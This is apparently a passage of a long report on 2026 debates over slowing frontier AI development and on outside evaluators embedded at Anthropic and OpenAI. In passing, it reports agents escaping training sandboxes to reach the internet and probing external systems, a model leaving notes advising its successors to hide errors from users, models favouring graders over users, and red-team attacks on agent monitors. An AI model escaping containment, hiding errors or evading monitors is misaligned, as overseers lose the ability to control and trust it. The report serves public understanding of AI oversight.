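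Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. Its founders want stronger safeguards and want to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", The Irish Times reported. Of the staff efforts in 2026, this one was aimed most directly at making promises last. An organisation that spans several companies could also survive the departure or dismissal of any one member. But the coalition's membership and budget are not publicly known, and there is no public record of it making a company keep a promise.

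On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet.

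Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. Current models do show how things go wrong, so researchers could put extra time to use, and he thought another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
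2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised the same access for evaluators. Demis Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. None of them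 endorsed a specific limit on speed. Altman had told his staff earlier that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, so his commitment depends on what those rivals do.

How much of this the staff caused is unclear. Amodei's stated reasons had nothing to do with Coxon, and he had already signed the July statement. Staff influence shows more clearly in the terms of the debate. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July statement and linked to it. Within two months of the statement's publication, the heads of four rival companies were using the idea.

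### A limit on design

That summer, Mikita Balesni proposed to OpenAI's leaders that companies agree not to adopt designs in which a model does more of its thinking in the numbers inside its network, instead of writing it out in words that monitors can read. Such designs might make models more capable, but they would leave monitors much less to read. In October, Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak repeated the request.

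Such a limit has some advantages over a limit on speed. Companies could go on competing in every other way, and an inspector could probably check a model's design more easily than the pace of a company's research. But as with a limit on speed, a company that refuses the unreadable design falls behind its competitors if that design works better. OpenAI used this point in its reply to the three researchers, saying that preserving monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry.

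No company has announced such a commitment. OpenAI wrote in November that it measures monitorability during training and before release and studies what affects it. These measurements could show that a new model is harder to monitor than the last one, but a company still needs a rule for what to do in that case. OpenAI has not publicly promised to give up a design because it makes a model harder to monitor.

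### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI had already slowed some of its training over the summer. In September it paused training of an advanced model after an agent reached the real internet, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). On 20 September the agent, which was still in training, was supposed to answer a research question using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filters. It sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

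OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet*. (Inference means running a trained model.) It did not name the models or make clear whether training without tools could continue. It would lift the pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems to look for others. It also abandoned training the model involved.

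The pause became public on 25 September and ended on 1 October. *Nach Hacks* (cash.ch) reports that it lasted eleven days, which would mean it began on 20 September, the date of the incident. The wider pause came after the incident, so it may have been shorter.

OpenAI then adopted a stricter rule. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's AI agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside, so it decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. It built an offline copy of web content for the models to practise on. The rule was still in force in mid-November.

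Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale, had asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a bandage and resume as fast as possible. OpenAI's security response was more than a bandage. But the rule only contains models that try to break out and does not address why they try. OpenAI's training had already correctly penalised the agent for this behaviour, and the agent did it anyway.

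The September pause was real and presumably expensive, but it was a repair rather than pacing in the sense of the July statement. OpenAI stopped training because its containment had failed and resumed once it had fixed the containment. The conditions never involved the speed of progress. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. House Democrats asked OpenAI in late October to keep its models paused, but training had resumed four weeks earlier.

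### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's own steps are closer to pacing, because no accident forced them. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue.

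Anthropic is also testing a voluntary waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before using it to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

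Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved several dozen technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and related work in recent months, and that more than 100 others are to follow. This is the most concrete transfer of resources in the episode, because colleagues can count the people who move, unlike the computing power OpenAI pledged in 2023.

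Anthropic had first disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus, describing it as a way to protect its model weights from theft. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) records some critics' suspicion that the company missed its schedule and later presented the delay as restraint. The prospectus weakens that suspicion, since giving a false reason there could have brought legal penalties. But it also suggests that security was the main motive, and that alignment became more prominent when Amodei wrote for the public.

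### What exists by December 2026

The table compares what staff and executives asked for with what they got.

| Request | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A US-backed international effort to develop tools for pacing | Signatories of the July statement | No known programme or budget; the US and China have agreed to share information on AI dangers and set up an incident hotline |
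| An agreement among companies to limit the rate of progress | Amodei, with general support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | None; the White House Accord covers safety controls and not speed |
| An agreement not to build models that monitors cannot read | Balesni, Korbak and Wang | None |
| A temporary ban on more capable models | Coxon, as something that might prove necessary | A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until Congress regulates it, but Congress has not passed it |
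| A legal waiting period before new models help build their successors | Amodei | No federal law; Anthropic is testing a shorter period by itself |

The July request depended mainly on the US government, and President Trump rejected the idea in September. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. The hotline is useful for reporting accidents, but it gives neither country a way to check whether the other has slowed down.

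Public releases did not visibly slow either. Ten days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn, and Anthropic released its most powerful models so far on 9 November, one of them only to approved organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC.

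The companies did hold some models back. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In November, it wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but it gave no figures. Anthropic is reportedly delaying further frontier releases until it can detect misuse better.

Withholding a finished model protects the public from misuse, but it does much less to reduce misalignment risk, because an unreleased model can still do damage, as one did at Hugging Face. That risk depends on how fast companies improve the models they use internally, and METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. Musk's forecast that research would continue while companies withheld some of the results describes the autumn of 2026 quite well.

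### Antitrust law, share listings and China

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and people close to the companies told the New York Times that executives feared this. The fear is reasonable, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating a slowdown. It also helps explain why the July signatories addressed the government, which can authorise or organise what companies may not arrange among themselves. But competition law does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself, as Anthropic's delay shows.

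Share listings create a different pressure. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases was essential to staying at the frontier. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies' promises, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The rise may have had another cause, since Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it used to buy.

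China is the hardest obstacle to a slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, yet he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown that long would use up the lead unless China slowed too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he proposes holding China back by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft and copying. But these measures make it harder to win China's cooperation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

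### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Karpf grants that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race at the time, and that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they hinder it. He wants existing regulators to enforce the law more aggressively instead of letting the industry design its own oversight. Others fear that only companies with large legal departments could cope with the rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that if Amodei really thinks AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

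Sacks's point is close to Coxon's, although they want opposite things. Amodei replies that a careful company at the front pulls others towards better practices, because staff and customers reward those practices. He concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei never explains how the company would find out.

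Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the warnings from Coxon, who gave up his job, and Hubinger, who said publicly that his employer had no plan for the main problem. It better explains the proposals that executives chose to make, nearly all of which would also bind rivals. The executives could still be sincere, and binding rivals does not make the proposals bad, since a limit on one company would achieve little.

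Companies' actions in Washington are a better guide to their commitments than their essays. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the second essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was its own weak draft, and that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he suggests testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities. He will have the chance when the new Congress begins in January, though Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

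As of December 2026, no agreement, public body or government programme exists to pace AI development, and no company has announced a ban on models that monitors cannot read. The only measures still in force are OpenAI's rule against live internet access in frontier training and Anthropic's delay and waiting period. The companies adopted these measures unilaterally and can end them the same way.

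## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Most of Amodei's September 2026 proposals need the cooperation of rivals or governments, but a company can let outsiders inspect its work without either. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work on a company's premises or systems and see much more than the public does. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give them roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic agreed to terms close to that promise in October, while OpenAI signed considerably narrower agreements in November.

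### What a test from outside misses

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of this approach:

- Companies use models internally long before release, and some of the most severe risks may arise then. A misaligned model might start running without permission inside the company, or tamper with its successor.
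- Many dangers depend on how a company handles a model as well as on the model itself. An outsider who has only the model cannot tell whether the company monitors every use of it, or what staff do when it behaves alarmingly.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

At least the first two weaknesses mattered in the Hugging Face incident. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, a day before OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a suspicious test run. An outside evaluator of GPT-5.6 Sol would not normally have learned of that advice or seen the unreleased research model that did most of the damage in July.

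Evaluators inside a company can also examine training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an evaluator who can question a series of them can see when a bad habit appears and whether it is getting worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly put the preferences of whatever grades them above the user's instructions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had also found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might notice some of this behaviour but could hardly work out what in training had caused it.

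### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR first tried this kind of work at Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. He found several new weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a broader pilot, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents the companies used internally.

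OpenAI had its own monitoring attacked that summer by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They worked at the company from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that "never left the premises".

The two researchers found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes. The researchers tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. When they first published, on 22 October, their results described an old version of the system.

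OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore cannot know whether OpenAI removed anything important. The arrangement gave OpenAI a useful security review but gave the public very little it could use to hold the company to account. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the two groups said they had not designed the pilot to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system and expected more openness next time.

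METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which overlapped with the pilot, shows how a short visit can mislead. The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July. As METR (2026) explains, they returned on 5 August to ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them. They returned again on 15 August, when OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts because the investigators had pointed out gaps. If they had ended their investigation on 31 July, they would have had to draw their conclusions from incomplete data, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

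### The September promises and the talks that followed

On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Amodei committed Anthropic to the same thing in an essay that day. Amodei also thought evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI wrote that they should have "editorial independence".

OpenAI added that the company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. This conflicts with the idea of employee-like access. An employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague or open another file, but an assessor may be unable to investigate further if that would go beyond the agreed scope.

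That month, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out evaluators' own minimum conditions. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The evaluators behind the letter also argued that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

In private, the companies were asking for much more control over evaluators' reports than their leaders had suggested. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, and both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled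 their own conclusions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only when the evaluator was new. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

The companies' main worry, a reasonable one, was that evaluators would leak trade secrets to rivals. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. But an evaluator may need the facts a rival would most like to know, such as how a company trains its models, to judge the risk.

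One idea in the talks was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A strict version would have been damaging, because few organisations can do this work. METR has since signed with both companies, so no such ban seems to cover whole organisations, although one could still cover individual researchers.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement on 15 October, a day after METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic compared the six to the inspectors that bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

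METR is so far the only organisation in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating for outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes how the tiers differ. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is now in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and almost as much access as an employee.

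A company can use such tiers to build trust gradually, but it also decides who moves up. An evaluator in the lowest tier who wants better access has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November and gave each assessor a different job:

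- Apollo Research is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
- Transluce is to look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training.
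- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That seems right, since Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI train models better. The work may well make the models safer, but it should count for little as outside scrutiny.

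Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to try next. It can question checkpoints from the run and read records of what the models did and what the monitors flagged. But under the terms OpenAI has described, it cannot follow a lead into another run.

Apollo has published the most about its terms, so the table compares them with METR's at Anthropic. Each arrangement involves six evaluators.

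| Subject | Promised in September | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No fixed period | No end date announced | Four months |
| Systems open to the assessor | Comparable to an employee's | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed questions, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic said evaluators could speak with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
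| Excluded subjects | None specified | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, and material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Redaction | OpenAI wanted to protect sensitive information | Narrow categories, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
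| Right to publish | Independent of the company's editorial control | No prior approval | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions, but restrictions on using what staff say |
| Who pays | Anthropic had not settled a standard | Probably METR, because Anthropic planned for nonprofits to use their own funds | Not publicly known |
| Who can end it | Not specified | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

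The last row matters most for how long the arrangements survive. Both arrangements are voluntary, and the companies own the offices and laptops, so either company could presumably end its arrangement by withdrawing access. Bad publicity would deter them for a while. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors but does not specify how they should work, so a company could replace a demanding evaluator with a more lenient one and still claim to comply.

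Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture, meaning a model's design, could also matter because the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wanted companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. METR can still measure how readable a model's reasoning is, but it may be unable to tell the public which design change made the reasoning less readable. News reports differ on how broad the exclusion is. NDTV lists architecture among the subjects closed to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions only the redaction of "certain" details.

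Good terms do not guarantee much public evidence. METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed was heavily redacted, although METR had begun that work before the agreement, so separate terms may have applied. METR could at least tell readers about the redactions, which it could not do independently after the summer pilot at OpenAI.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says evaluators must be independent of the company and so cannot own its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can afford to forgo Anthropic's funding because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

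But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September, was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Faculty therefore cannot meet the standard of independence that Punto Informatico describes, or the evaluators' condition about commercial ties. Anthropic has said Faculty will test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Those tests may be competent, but Accenture has a lot to lose if it embarrasses a business partner.

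Nonprofit evaluators that fund their own work avoid financial pressure from AI companies, but the companies still control their access. METR has admitted that concern about access influenced how it drafted its Hugging Face report.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Safety researchers immediately objected that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney von Arx of Nightingale says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show how staff discuss problems with one another. She values conversations with staff because "they help you find your blind spots".

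Apollo's rules show how hard such conversations could be. Suppose an OpenAI engineer believes that a monitor was switched off during an important training run and wants to tell Apollo:

1. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation.
2. If they do talk, Apollo cannot publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
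3. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The third step is a real protection because OpenAI cannot refuse in secret. The first is more worrying because the engineer would have to tell the company about the conversation beforehand. OpenAI recently dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's former technical contact, over his dealings with outsiders, so an engineer with something awkward to report may well keep quiet.

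OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI is right that there is no official standard. The EU's code of practice, for example, expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. But OpenAI could have carried out Altman's promise without an official standard, since it knows what access its own employees have. It could also have copied Anthropic's agreement, which had been public for a month. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

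A better defence of OpenAI is that six people can review only a limited amount. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made this point against Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that METR's team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. LinkedIn figures from July suggest that Anthropic had about 5,600 employees, or more than 900 for each evaluator. A small team with a few precise questions might learn more than one free to look anywhere. This would justify a narrow assignment, but not restricting whom the assessors can talk to while they carry it out.

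By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how narrow the assignment was. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted its full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had expected to examine four things: whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Meinke is right, Apollo could probably answer only part of the first question. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits might prevent a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

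OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages, so the two sides may be talking about different ones. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised access to a selection of released and unreleased models, which is more than access to part of one model's training. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right has already proved useful, because outsiders learned of the problem within three weeks of the announcement rather than after the four months ended.

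### How much staff had to do with it

The companies had begun giving METR access before the Hugging Face incident. Rein finished his work at Anthropic by March. OpenAI's pilot started on 21 July, one day after the company linked its agents to the break-in, and OpenAI could hardly have arranged three weeks of access to its internal systems in a day. The incident more likely prompted the move from occasional visits to a general promise of access, since Amodei cited it in the essay where he made Anthropic's pledge.

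OpenAI probably followed so quickly because of its rivalry with Anthropic. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on the day it appeared, when refusing would have made OpenAI look secretive. But Anthropic's example had less influence on the details. OpenAI had a month to study Anthropic's agreement with METR and still chose narrower terms.

Political pressure seems to have mattered more by November. ITPro reported that OpenAI said its agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it does not require employee-like access. California sued OpenAI on the day of the announcement, but the lawsuit can at most have affected the timing, since the company must have negotiated with four organisations well before then.

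The evidence for staff influence is thinner. OpenAI signed with METR less than six weeks after the three dismissed researchers published their letter. The letter may have made leaving METR out more embarrassing, but Altman had made his promise before they wrote it, and OpenAI did not give assessors the broad access they wanted. Anthropic's chief executive proposed the idea himself, and there is no public sign that staff had to push him.

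People who have worked at the companies contributed less directly, by helping to build the organisations that now assess those companies. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Apollo's founders included Mikita Balesni. METR had argued since January 2025 that testing models just before release was not enough. When the companies needed outsiders the public might believe, these organisations already had the skills and a plan for the work. Without them, the companies would probably have relied more on commercial partners such as Accenture.

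As of December 2026, METR has near-employee access at Anthropic. OpenAI has four outside assessors on narrower terms and disputes Apollo's account of how much Apollo may examine. Both companies granted this access voluntarily, and neither is publicly known to have bound itself to continue it.
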